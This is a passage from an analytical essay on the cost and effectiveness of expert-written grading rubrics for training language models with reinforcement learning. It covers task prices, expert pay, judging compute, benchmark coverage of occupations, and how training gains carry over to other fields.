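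A 27-point gap in judging is compatible with the much smaller gap that Gunjal and colleagues found in training. GRPO counts only differences within a group, so a pointless criterion that all sixteen answers meet barely changes the advantages. A bad criterion does harm when it puts a worse answer above a better one. RubricBench consists of pairs in which that is especially likely, and an ordinary training set would contain fewer of them.

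*PanCanBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on questions about pancreatic cancer, offers some support for this explanation. Models scored 17.9 points higher on average with AI-generated rubrics than with human-curated ones, but 18 of the 22 moved by no more than one place in the ranking. The AI-generated rubrics could still be poor for training strong models, because the best model already scored 95.2% with them.

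### A smaller part for experts

Several approaches use a limited amount of expert work to guide a model, for example by showing it expert rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written criteria with physicians' criteria from HealthBench. The models captured the general intent of a question but missed much of the clinical detail. Adding a few examples to the instructions helped only modestly. The models' criteria came closer to the physicians' when the system retrieved expert rubrics for similar questions, or when the researchers fine-tuned the model on expert rubrics. These comparisons measure resemblance, not usefulness in training, but they suggest that one expert rubric can help a model write many others. In RubricBench, the method that found the most human criteria also started from a list of broad standards that people had compiled.

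Experts can also judge answers instead of writing criteria. Mehta and colleagues describe how researchers at Meta did this for AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following with more than 1,600 prompts and expert-curated rubrics. For training, people wrote the prompts and a model generated the rubrics. The researchers then fine-tuned a judge model, or verifier, on human judgements of whether answers met the criteria. The verifier's agreement with people, measured by F1, was 0.728, against 0.515 for an ordinary language model. F1 penalises both wrong positive verdicts and missed ones, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

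Mehta and colleagues conclude that small amounts of expert supervision greatly improve automated rubrics, but their result supports a narrower claim because the verifier applies criteria and does not write them. Even a perfect verifier would reward an answer with the invented interest rate if the rubric required only correct arithmetic. Expert judgements can correct how a model applies a criterion, but someone or something else has to identify missing criteria.

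The Meta method raised the trained model's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points. Surge AI's small model gained 8.4 points on the same test after training on about 900 ComplexConstraints tasks with expert-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues call this comparison only suggestive because the base models and training methods differed. Surge AI also made the comparison itself, and a difference of 1.7 points between two such different experiments isn't enough to show which kind of rubric is better.

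In a more recent approach, a model revises the criteria during training. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts with an existing rubric and pauses at intervals so that a model can review the trained model's current answers. Where an answer has earned points it did not deserve, the reviewing model proposes clearer wording. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure. A criterion that an answer "considers the patient's location" could pass an answer that only mentioned regional differences, so the revised version requires the answer to ask where the patient lives.

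The method keeps a revision only if it makes the judge agree better with held-out reference judgements and a separate review finds that the meaning is intact. People could supply those judgements once and use them to check many revisions. The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test built from medical research papers, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training. But Fan and Yoon changed several parts of the reward at once, so the gain does not measure the value of the revisions alone. Because the original rubric fixes the requirements, revision can make a criterion more precise but can't add one that the rubric's author forgot.

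### What newer models might change

These studies used models of different ages, and in the training experiments the model that wrote the criteria was much stronger than the one that learned from them.

| Study | Wrote the rubrics | Trained on them | Judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o and o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Li and colleagues | several, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-120B |
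| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-5.1 as reviewer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Zhang and colleagues | seven models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus | none | the same seven models |

Newer models should write better criteria, but the evidence on how fast this happens is mixed. In RubricBench, judges using their own rubrics were right 46.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 60.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, but the figure for GPT-5.1 was only 54.6%, lower than for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap to human rubrics was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro and largest for GPT-5.1. If better general ability were enough to close the gap, it should have shrunk more regularly. However, Zhang and colleagues used simple instructions, and Li and colleagues got much better training results from a more elaborate process. RubricBench's human rubrics are reusable, so repeating the judging test with each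 new model would be cheap.

A frontier laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger one to write the rubrics. Foody accepts that a weak model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes, and the three training experiments in the table are examples of this. They are good evidence that a company with a modest model can do without most expert-written rubrics, but weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic can.

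One result in *Rubrics as Rewards* comes closer to the laboratories' situation. Gunjal and colleagues had models of several sizes write HealthBench rubrics without reference answers, then trained the same small model on each set of rubrics. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics in the earlier comparison, although the training set was slightly larger. Rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the same size and about the same strength as the model being trained, led to 31.9%, which is within three points of the score from physicians' rubrics and eight points above the score from the simple rating.

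GPT-4o-mini still judged the answers in that experiment, so the small model did not have to recognise good work by itself. HealthBench questions also have a large published literature behind them, and even a small model has been trained on some of it. It would be harder for a frontier model to write criteria for a 100-hour legal or financial project, with no reference answer and a judge no stronger than itself. If those criteria were good enough, laboratories would have much less reason to pay for rubrics, even if they still bought the tasks and documents.

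## Whether the cost behaves like the cost of compute

A lab can order another hundred thousand chips, and the last one will work as well as the first. Each new generation of chips does the same operation for less money. The same chip can also be used for any subject, training a model on law one day and medicine the next. Foody and Mechanize expect spending on expert-written rubrics to rise along with spending on chips, which is easier to believe if experts' time has at least some of these advantages.

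Unlike compute, expert labor can't be moved between subjects. A tax lawyer can't write grading criteria for cardiology, so a training-data firm needs separate experts for each subject. When a laboratory switches from legal to medical training, it can use the same chips, but the lawyers' project ends and the firm has to recruit physicians.

### Buying expert hours in bulk

Sellers have shown that they can find people quickly. In late 2025 Mercor paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at an average of $85 an hour, or about 17,600 hours a day, according to Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises $350M at $10B valuation*. By September 2026 the company's website listed payments of over $4 million a day at an average of $111 an hour, or about 36,000 hours a day, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The hours roughly doubled within a year, while the average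 rate rose by 31%. Mercor supplied all of these figures, and some of its growth came at the expense of Scale AI, so the industry as a whole probably grew more slowly.

Turning the hours into good tasks is harder. For a piece published in early 2026, Barber and Denain spoke to or corresponded with 18 people at start-ups that build training tasks, at newer AI laboratories and at the largest ones. The founder of one start-up told them that experts aren't hard to find, but that "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. A researcher at a newer laboratory described the daily work of motivating contractors, confirming they had checked their tasks, and making sure they were not just using language models.

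Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, thinks the project she works on has hundreds of workers, perhaps more. She described it to a reporter for an article that El Cronista published in Spanish in July 2026 as *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. Her team of 40 writes instructions for social-work tasks based on invented cases, such as drafting the developmental history of a pupil who needs a special education plan. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third fills in further information. Each worker can introduce inconsistency, and all of them need supervision.

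A factory can test a chip before shipping it, but a defective task may go unnoticed until a model has trained on it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known software-repair test, after an audit found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks, according to a November 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The auditors had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate across all 500 is lower, but it is at least 16%. Those tasks had these problems even though people had already checked them and software grades them. A rubric leaves more room for error because its criteria can be wrong, vague or missing. Huxiu also reports that model developers have blacklisted suppliers over poor data, and that some sellers are said to pay experts to put their names on synthetic data.

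Buyers therefore depend on the few firms that have learned to manage this work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for training environments, the simulated workplaces and other settings in which models attempt tasks. Lawfare says switching away from these companies is too costly. One founder told Barber and Denain that "substantially more" of the work had moved in-house, but a laboratory that manages the experts itself has the same quality-control problem.

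### What a task costs

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder said that $20,000 was possible but rare, and such prices are mostly for unusually complex software work. These prices cover tasks of all kinds, many of which software can grade, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a task with an expert-written rubric.

The range is easier to judge in hours of expert time. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that share and $111 an hour, a $200 task pays for a little over one hour, and a $2,000 task pays for about twelve. Surge AI puts at least two experts on every rubric, and an hour would hardly be enough for the author alone, so careful rubrics probably belong in the upper half of the range.

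Exclusivity raises the price further. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that laboratories pay about four to five times as much for tasks nobody else may buy. A seller would charge roughly that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same task to four or five customers. Sharing makes rubrics somewhat more like software, because several buyers split the cost of writing them, but it also lets a laboratory's competitors train on the same material. The market for shared tasks extends to China, where laboratories buy roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data from American firms, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

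In August 2025, Mechanize predicted that tasks would cost a few thousand dollars each within about a year. Most published prices are lower.

| Published | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Mechanize's prediction | a task for a flagship model | a few thousand dollars |
| Early 2026, Barber and Denain | most tasks | $200 to $2,000 |
| Early 2026, Barber and Denain | the most complex software tasks | up to $20,000 |
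| 2026, Foody | Mercor's full range | $50 to $10,000 |
| November 2026, Huxiu | a record of how someone used an application | about $150 to $440 |
| November 2026, Huxiu | a complete record of a piece of office work | about $1,500 |

The last two rows are converted from prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan and about 10,000 yuan. Those prices are for records of people's work, some of which come without any means of grading. The prices are useful mainly because they are recent.

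On this evidence, the prediction came true for some demanding tasks but not for the typical one, which is close to what Greenblatt had expected. The test is incomplete, because Barber and Denain gathered their prices about seven months before the year was up, and no comparable survey has appeared since. Their range also covers all buyers and all models, whereas Erdil and colleagues were writing about flagship models, for which laboratories presumably buy the best tasks. Barber and Denain don't specify whether their usual range is for tasks that several laboratories share. If it is, an exclusive version would cost $800 to $10,000, and the prediction would look much closer to right.

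### Spending on tasks and spending on compute

Barber and Denain also compared total budgets. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, while OpenAI's computing for research and development was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The first figure is about 5% of the second, but they come from different companies, and Anthropic is the smaller. Barber and Denain allow for the difference in size and still conclude that compute spending will dwarf spending on environments.

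Later figures for spending on environments disagree. According to a digest by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026), Nathan Lambert wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had paid more than $10 million for single environments and were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is less than the $1 billion Anthropic had discussed. Lawfare wrote in September that laboratories spend billions every year. Spending by Mercor's customers has grown since then, and the company's claimed run rate of $3 billion is already large next to $19 billion. About nine-tenths of the $3 billion would come from model developers if the share from early 2026 still holds, but that money comes from many laboratories and pays for more than training tasks.

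If the sellers' figures are right, spending on expert data grew faster than spending on compute in 2026, from a much smaller base. This fits the view that the two can grow together. The growth could also be a one-time adjustment by laboratories that had bought too few good tasks, in which case it will slow once they have caught up.

### Hourly pay and the price of tokens

An index of what customers pay to use AI models fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. But in May, The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) had described rising prices and a shortage of chips and data centres. Compute gets cheaper over the long run, but a laboratory can still face a year of high prices or shortages.

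Experts have become more expensive. Mercor's average has risen from $85 to $111, and Foody gave Fast Company a figure of about $125. The table shows what firms were paying or offering in the autumn of 2026. The rates for the civil rights attorney, physicists and software engineers come from Bloomberg, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the rest come from Dagens PS.

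| Work | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Simple AI training tasks | 12 to 25 |
| AI trainers, average | 31 |
| Software engineers | up to 120 |
| Lawyers, Mercor | 60 to 150 |
| Finance specialists, Mercor | 60 to 180 |
| Condensed-matter physicists | 170 |
| Physicians, Mercor | 110 to 250 |
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 |

Most of these are advertised rates, which can be higher than what people end up earning. Part of the rise in Mercor's average may come from a change in who does the work. If a firm hires more physicians and fewer generalists, its average goes up even if nobody gets a raise. This would explain how the average could rise while workers such as Katya reported falling pay.

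Dagens PS also reports that demand for experts is three to four times the supply. The claim comes from Mercor's chief executive, Foody, who told Fast Company that laboratories want three to four times as much as Mercor can deliver. His figure covers only Mercor, and he has an obvious interest in making demand sound high. A shortage of qualified people would also be hard to reconcile with other evidence. Barber and Denain's founder had little trouble finding experts, and many of those on the platforms were waiting for work. Mercor's hours doubled without a doubling of pay. The shortage is probably in the capacity to turn expert hours into tasks that laboratories will accept.

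Experts may produce more per hour even if their hourly pay doesn't fall. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Part of the cost of producing expert data is therefore already a computing cost, though contractors' pay is separate and presumably larger. Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company has told investors that it expects 56% by 2030. That would cut the contractors' share of each dollar of revenue from about 67 cents to at most 44. Mercor could reach that margin by automating checks, paying less per task or charging more, and only some of these would make rubrics cheaper for a laboratory.

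### Tasks that models outgrow

A task can become useless to the model it was written for within one training run, whereas a chip does useful work for years, even after faster ones come out. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of its attempts at a new task, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Some tasks that a model always fails at first become learnable later in the run. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a builder might discard the task and move on to harder ones.

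The group size explains the lower limit. If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, a group of 64 answers has a 73% chance of including at least one success to learn from, compared with 28% for a group of 16. The upper limit is harder to explain, because at a 70% pass rate nearly every group still mixes successes and failures. A laboratory that drops the task at that point gives up some signal because it expects to learn more from using the same compute on a harder task.

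Rubrics give partial credit, so a pass rate means something different for them. The median rubric in Surge AI's training set has 19 criteria. A model that meets each one 98% of the time, independently, meets all 19 on 68% of its attempts. Its average reward is already 0.98, and most of its failures miss a single criterion. By the time such a task reaches the 70% line, the model has very little left to learn from its rubric.

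An expert-written task can have a very short useful life. In an extreme example reported by Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for Surge AI, constructs problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and the latest version of ChatGPT solves them in half an hour. Models have improved faster at mathematics than in most fields, and a rubric for a good lease review probably lasts longer. Nobody has published data on how long expert-written tasks typically last.

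The cost depends heavily on how long tasks stay useful. Suppose a laboratory wants 100,000 useful tasks available at all times and pays $1,000 for each. If a task lasts a year, replacements cost $100 million a year. If faster progress cuts that to four months, they cost $300 million a year. The replacements also have to be harder than the tasks they replace, so each may need more expert hours.

Old tasks keep some value after the strongest model has mastered them. They can still train a smaller model, as in Surge AI's experiment with tasks tuned against a frontier model. A seller can offer them to laboratories that are further behind, and a laboratory can keep them to test whether new models have lost an old skill. Another model can also learn by imitating successful attempts at them. A founder told Barber and Denain that this interests trailing laboratories more than reinforcement learning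 does. The frontier laboratory, which pays for the hardest new tasks, gets the least from these uses.

### The compute that judging uses

A rubric costs money every time a judge model applies it. If a model writes 64 answers to one prompt, the group size Mechanize assumed, and the rubric has 19 criteria, a judge that takes each criterion separately has to return 64 × 19 = 1,216 verdicts, rereading the answer each time. With 2,000 tokens per answer and 200 for the question and criterion, the judge reads about 2.7 million tokens, compared with the 128,000 the model wrote. At the September price of 99 cents per million tokens, the judging costs about $2.65 per prompt. If each answer were a 50,000-token report, it would cost about $60.

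$2.65 is very little next to a task price of $200 or more, even if the laboratory uses the task five times. The time that judging takes matters more. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) timed the parts of a training step and found that judging took the longest in every condition they tested. Laboratories can avoid much of this time by asking for one mark for the whole rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues did, but they lose the separate verdict on each criterion.

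Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group. Such criteria have no effect on the advantages when the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. A judge that could predict which criteria would separate the answers could skip the others.

Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Examiners have long known that a question nearly everyone gets right reveals little about who is the better student. The method treats each criterion as an exam question with two properties, a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. For an answer of quality z:

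probability of meeting the criterion = F(a × (z − b))

F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when quality equals difficulty. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and the program corrects those predictions with new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all of an answer's verdicts, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average. Two answers with the same points can therefore get different rewards if one met harder criteria.

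The same formula predicts how much each unjudged criterion would reveal. A criterion reveals most when an answer has an even chance of meeting it, and only about a fifth as much when the chance is 98%. The program picks the most informative criterion for the group, has the judge apply it, updates its estimates of quality and repeats until the budget runs out.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on four collections of rubrics, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge and eight answers per prompt. The scores are the share of available points earned, averaged over the four collections.

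| Reward | Criteria judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | all | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum | a random half | 71.4 |
| Rubric Response Theory | a random half | 73.2 |
| Rubric Response Theory | the most informative half | 73.9 |
| Rubric Response Theory | all | 75.2 |

Judging a random half with the ordinary weighted sum lost about two-thirds of the benefit of training, while choosing the half with the new method lost none. On the medical and science collections, the new method cut the number of judge requests by 49% and shortened each training step by 23.5% to 28.7%, so the same hardware could do roughly 31% to 40% more steps in the same time. These reductions imply that judging had been taking up about half of each step.

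The time saved is more convincing than the scores. Each row comes from one training run, so a difference of about a point could be due to chance, and with two other small models the full method scored almost the same as the weighted sum. The time saved would be smaller for long tasks, where a model may work for hours before it produces anything to judge.

Skipping criteria is particularly dangerous in medicine. In the fever rubric, the penalty for recommending aspirin matters because almost no answer should incur it. A criterion that nearly every answer satisfies is uninformative, so the program would tend to skip it. If the model later began to recommend aspirin, the program might skip the criterion that would catch the error. Laboratories could always judge a short list of safety criteria, though this would reduce the savings. The method also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure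 one underlying quality, and Yazdani and colleagues note that rubrics with real trade-offs, for example between brevity and completeness, may need more than one.

The cost of judging behaves most like the cost of compute because judging is done with compute. It falls when tokens get cheaper, and better methods can reduce it. Writing tasks and replacing those that become too easy for models still depend on people.

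### Measuring the gain per dollar

In the earlier formula, r measures how much a task improves when its authors have a larger budget. Whether spending on rubrics can keep pace with spending on compute depends on whether r holds steady as prices rise. A laboratory would have to measure r at several levels of spending to find out.

A laboratory could commission the same set of tasks at $250, $1,000 and $4,000 each, train identical models on each set with the same compute, and test them on work that appeared in none of the sets. If the gains were 5, 10 and 20 points, each fourfold increase in spending would have doubled the gain, so r would be 0.5 throughout and the price of a task should match the cost of the compute it uses. If the gains were 5, 10 and 12 points, r would have dropped to about 0.13 between the two higher levels, and the right price would be only about 15% of the compute cost.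 With only two levels, the laboratory couldn't distinguish these cases.

The effect of the number of tasks needs a separate test, which RubricBench did not run. In Mercor's corporate law demonstration, training on 1,800 tasks produced a gain of about 22 points. Training on 225, 450 and 900 of the same tasks would give three more results to compare, without any new writing. At the demonstration's $278 of compute per task, these runs would cost about $440,000, and repeating each one to rule out luck would multiply that.

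Laboratories would also need records of how long tasks last in each field and what a task of fixed difficulty costs each year. If lawyers with better tools can write an equally hard task for less each year, the cost of expert-written rubrics is falling somewhat like the cost of computing.

Huxiu reports that some model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a batch of data and compare the results. An ablation at one level of spending shows whether that purchase was worth the money, and a series at several levels would show whether a larger purchase would also be worth it. No laboratory has published such a series.

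## Which work rubrics cover, and whether training spreads beyond it

The cost of expert-written rubrics also depends on how much work needs them, and on whether training on some occupations makes a model better at others.

### Mercor's benchmark map

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database divides the American workforce into 923 occupations and lists the tasks in each, 18,797 in all. Lawyers have 22, one of which is to prepare, draft and review legal documents. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how many of these tasks are covered by existing tests of AI models. Mercor chose 29 tests and had a language model match each question in them to every O*NET task it resembled. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

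By this standard the tests cover 924 listed tasks, or 4.9%, and 208 occupations, or 22.5%. Five questions are few, so coverage may be very thin even in those occupations. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
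| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Rubrics are more likely to cover a listed task if its occupation has a large total wage bill and language models can plausibly help with the task. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but almost none of the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree.

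Mercor calls these results provisional and says that an incomplete list of tests makes coverage look lower than it is. It also limited the number of tests per job family and left out tests that the best models have nearly mastered, so a task that models already do well can look like a gap. Mercor publishes these choices, but they deserve some scrutiny because it sells the kind of material that would fill the gaps.

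The map includes public tests and some of Mercor's unpublished test questions, but not the private tasks that laboratories buy for training. An occupation that is blank on the map may therefore already have thousands of private training tasks. This makes the map better evidence of what outsiders can measure than of what laboratories have taught their models.

The 29 tests also use several kinds of grading, and the rubric tests are probably more concentrated in a few fields than the map suggests. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, which describes the tests the company runs, lists five tests of professional work that use expert-written rubrics and have 2,914 tasks in total. Two of the five cover only law and contain 1,889 of those tasks, nearly two-thirds. The others cover accounting, medicine, banking, consulting and more law. An OpenAI test on the same list spans 44 occupations but has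 only 213 tasks, about five for each occupation.

### What full coverage would cost

Suppose a laboratory wanted 100 training tasks, each with an expert-written rubric, for every task that O*NET lists. At the usual prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, the cost would be:

18,797 × 100 = 1,879,700 training tasks

1,879,700 × $200 = about $0.4 billion

1,879,700 × $2,000 = about $3.8 billion

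That is between 2% and 20% of the $19 billion that OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost in 2026, so a large laboratory could afford it. Finding enough expert time would be harder. Given Mercor's average pay and the share of its revenue that goes to contractors, the work would take between 2.3 million and 23 million hours. Mercor supplied 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, so at the higher price the project would use all of its hours at that rate for more than two years.

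The figure of 100 is an assumption, but it gives a sensible total for each occupation. The average occupation has about 20 listed tasks, so it would get about 2,000 training tasks. That is close to the 1,800 in Mercor's corporate law demonstration, which left the model far from mastering the field. The estimate therefore covers the cost of one round of improvement in every occupation.

The estimate also leaves out upkeep. Replacing all the tasks would cost the same amount again each year if they lasted a year, and between $1.1 billion and $11.3 billion a year if they became too easy for models after four months.

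O*NET's categories are also broad. Its single entry for drafting legal documents includes wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts, so 100 training tasks split evenly would give each about 17. A legal test on Mercor's list, by the AI company Harvey, divides the law into 24 practice areas. Giving each area as many tasks as the corporate law demonstration used would take 43,200 tasks, about 20 times as many as the estimate allows for the whole profession.

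Rubrics for some specialisms also require documents that laboratories do not have. *FinProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, compares rubrics drafted from the task's prompt alone with rubrics based on real professional documents. Of its 57 occupations, 27 rely on regulatory formats, formal methods or institutions' private documents. For those 27, the rubrics based on documents covered 99.1% of the standards extracted from other documents of the same type, compared with 78.0% for the rubrics drafted from prompts. A laboratory would have to buy access to such documents or hire experts who know them well, in addition to paying for writing time.

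Long projects would raise the cost further. If an expert spent 100 hours producing a reference answer, that time would cost $11,100 at Mercor's average rate. If a tenth of the 1.88 million training tasks were like this, the reference answers would cost about $2.1 billion, not including the cost of writing criteria.

Other work can't be put in a prompt. O*NET's list of tasks for lawyers includes supervising legal assistants and presenting evidence in court. A rubric can grade a written plan for questioning a witness, but the lawyer still has to react to what the witness says. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it is to build a reinforcement-learning environment for each O*NET task. Its scoring instructions count subjective work as feasible if somebody can split it into checkable criteria. This is reasonable for reviewing a lease but optimistic for supervising people, where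 the result depends on how they respond over months. The cost estimate is too high for such work, because a laboratory would not buy 100 tasks that no model could attempt, but spending less would not mean that rubrics covered the work.

### Learning to follow many instructions

The estimate assumes that every listed task needs its own training tasks. Several experiments have tested whether training on some tasks carries over to others, and the most detailed of these is by Surge AI.

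Mehta and colleagues report that after training on about 900 ComplexConstraints tasks, the small Qwen model met 73.4% of the criteria on held-out tasks, up from 57.9%. A Qwen model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training.

They then tested the small model on two benchmarks written by other teams. On Meta's AdvancedIF, the share of tasks it passed outright rose 8.4 points, from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, the share rose 10.1 points, from 41.1% to 51.2%. These results are more convincing than the first one because Surge AI's experts did not write the tests.

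Every training task was a single request, but the largest gain came in conversations, where the model's score for keeping to earlier instructions on MultiChallenge rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. For example, if a user asks for a family-friendly karaoke playlist and, several messages later, asks for more songs, the model has to remember the restriction. Mehta and colleagues suggest that this uses the same skill as keeping track of 19 requirements in a single long request.

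The researchers ran the training only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs, and they trusted the rough size of the gains more than the exact figures. The tests were new to the model, but all three sets of tasks reward the same skill, following many instructions. The experiment is good evidence that this skill carries over to new formats, but it does not show whether training a model on business writing would make it better at, say, diagnosing patients.

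In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a smaller version of this experiment at the University of Pennsylvania and found a smaller effect. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four-fifths of 402 single-request tasks from AdvancedIF, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The judging cost about $12. On the remaining 81 tasks, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30.

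Even that gain is probably overstated. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the model at ten points during training and reported the best result, chosen and measured on the same 81 tasks. The highest of ten noisy scores tends to be partly luck. When they generated new answers and used a different judge model, the gain fell to 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The model also improved slightly on IFEval, a separate test of simple instructions that software can check, but a difference that large would appear 28% of the time even if training had no effect. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts.

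The two experiments differ in the number of tasks, the number of criteria and the training method, so comparing them does not show why Surge AI's gains were larger. In both, the model learned from the experts' criteria mostly how to answer a request, and much less about any particular field.

### From customer support to software

Surge AI's other experiments used longer tasks, in which a model operates programs and looks up records. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the customer-support department of an invented seller of computer parts, with over 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 software tools for working with them. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics. The researchers trained Z.ai's large model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and the share of criteria met as the reward. On 150 other tasks, the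 share it passed outright rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

GLM 4.6 also improved on tests from outside the simulated company. Its gain on another test of customer service for a shop is unsurprising. Its gain on Toolathlon is more interesting, because the 108 tasks in that test include grading students' assignments and managing computer servers. The model passed 18.8% of them before training and 25.6% afterwards. The number of tasks it passed on all three attempts rose from 10 to 19.

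The team attributes the gain to working patterns that the tasks share, such as collecting data in several steps and checking it against constraints. The trained model did best on data analysis and finance, and worst on monitoring computer systems and on the note-taking program Notion. These category scores cover only the trained model, so they don't show where training helped most.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether training spreads between less similar kinds of work. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model improved on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve problems in real software projects.

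| Trained on | Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | τ²-Bench Retail, customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Customer support | BFCL Parallel, calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer support | Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 programs | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Office tasks | Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Office tasks | BFCL-V4, calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
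| Office tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Ritchie and colleagues think the model already had the programming knowledge and that the spreadsheets taught it to organise its work better. After training, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of software attempts, up from 37.5%, and its code changes were about a quarter as long. In a task outside software, both versions had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a shop. The untrained model divided the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, wrote that this was strange and continued. The trained model set up the calculation correctly.

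These examples illustrate the change but don't show how common it was, because the researchers examined only tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained one passed. SWE-Bench Pro had 77 of these, but the overall gain of 5.8 points amounts to about 42 of its 731 tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 tasks that the untrained one passed.

This experiment is also less direct evidence about rubrics. Programs checked each criterion, with no judge model. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another company's model, so some of its new habits may have come from Kimi. Ritchie and colleagues report one training run and did not train a second model on an equal amount of software work, so the results don't show whether office tasks are an efficient way to improve programming.

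### From medicine to law and finance

The closest thing to a test of transfer between professions comes from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, Microsoft Research and Johns Hopkins University. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical tasks, with both tasks and rubrics written by language models. They then tested it, without further training, on two sets of non-medical tasks with expert-written rubrics. It gained 6.6 points on PRBench Hard, which has 550 legal and financial tasks, and 8.0 points on ProfBench, which has 40 report-writing tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting.

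The same model gained 14.2 points on the medical test that its training targeted. The gain in law and finance was roughly half as large, although the tests calculate their scores differently. A version of the method without the steps that repaired weak rubrics gained only 1.2 points on the legal and financial test and 4.7 on the reports. The quality of the training rubrics thus seems to have affected how far the improvement spread.

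Clinical tasks can't have taught the model securities law, so it probably learned something that all these fields reward, such as giving specific facts instead of just naming the right topics, or making better use of web search, which was available in every test. In the other direction, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that models trained with rubrics on general conversations also did better on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations graded on physicians' criteria. Some of those criteria concern communication, completeness and following instructions, which general training could improve without adding any medical knowledge.

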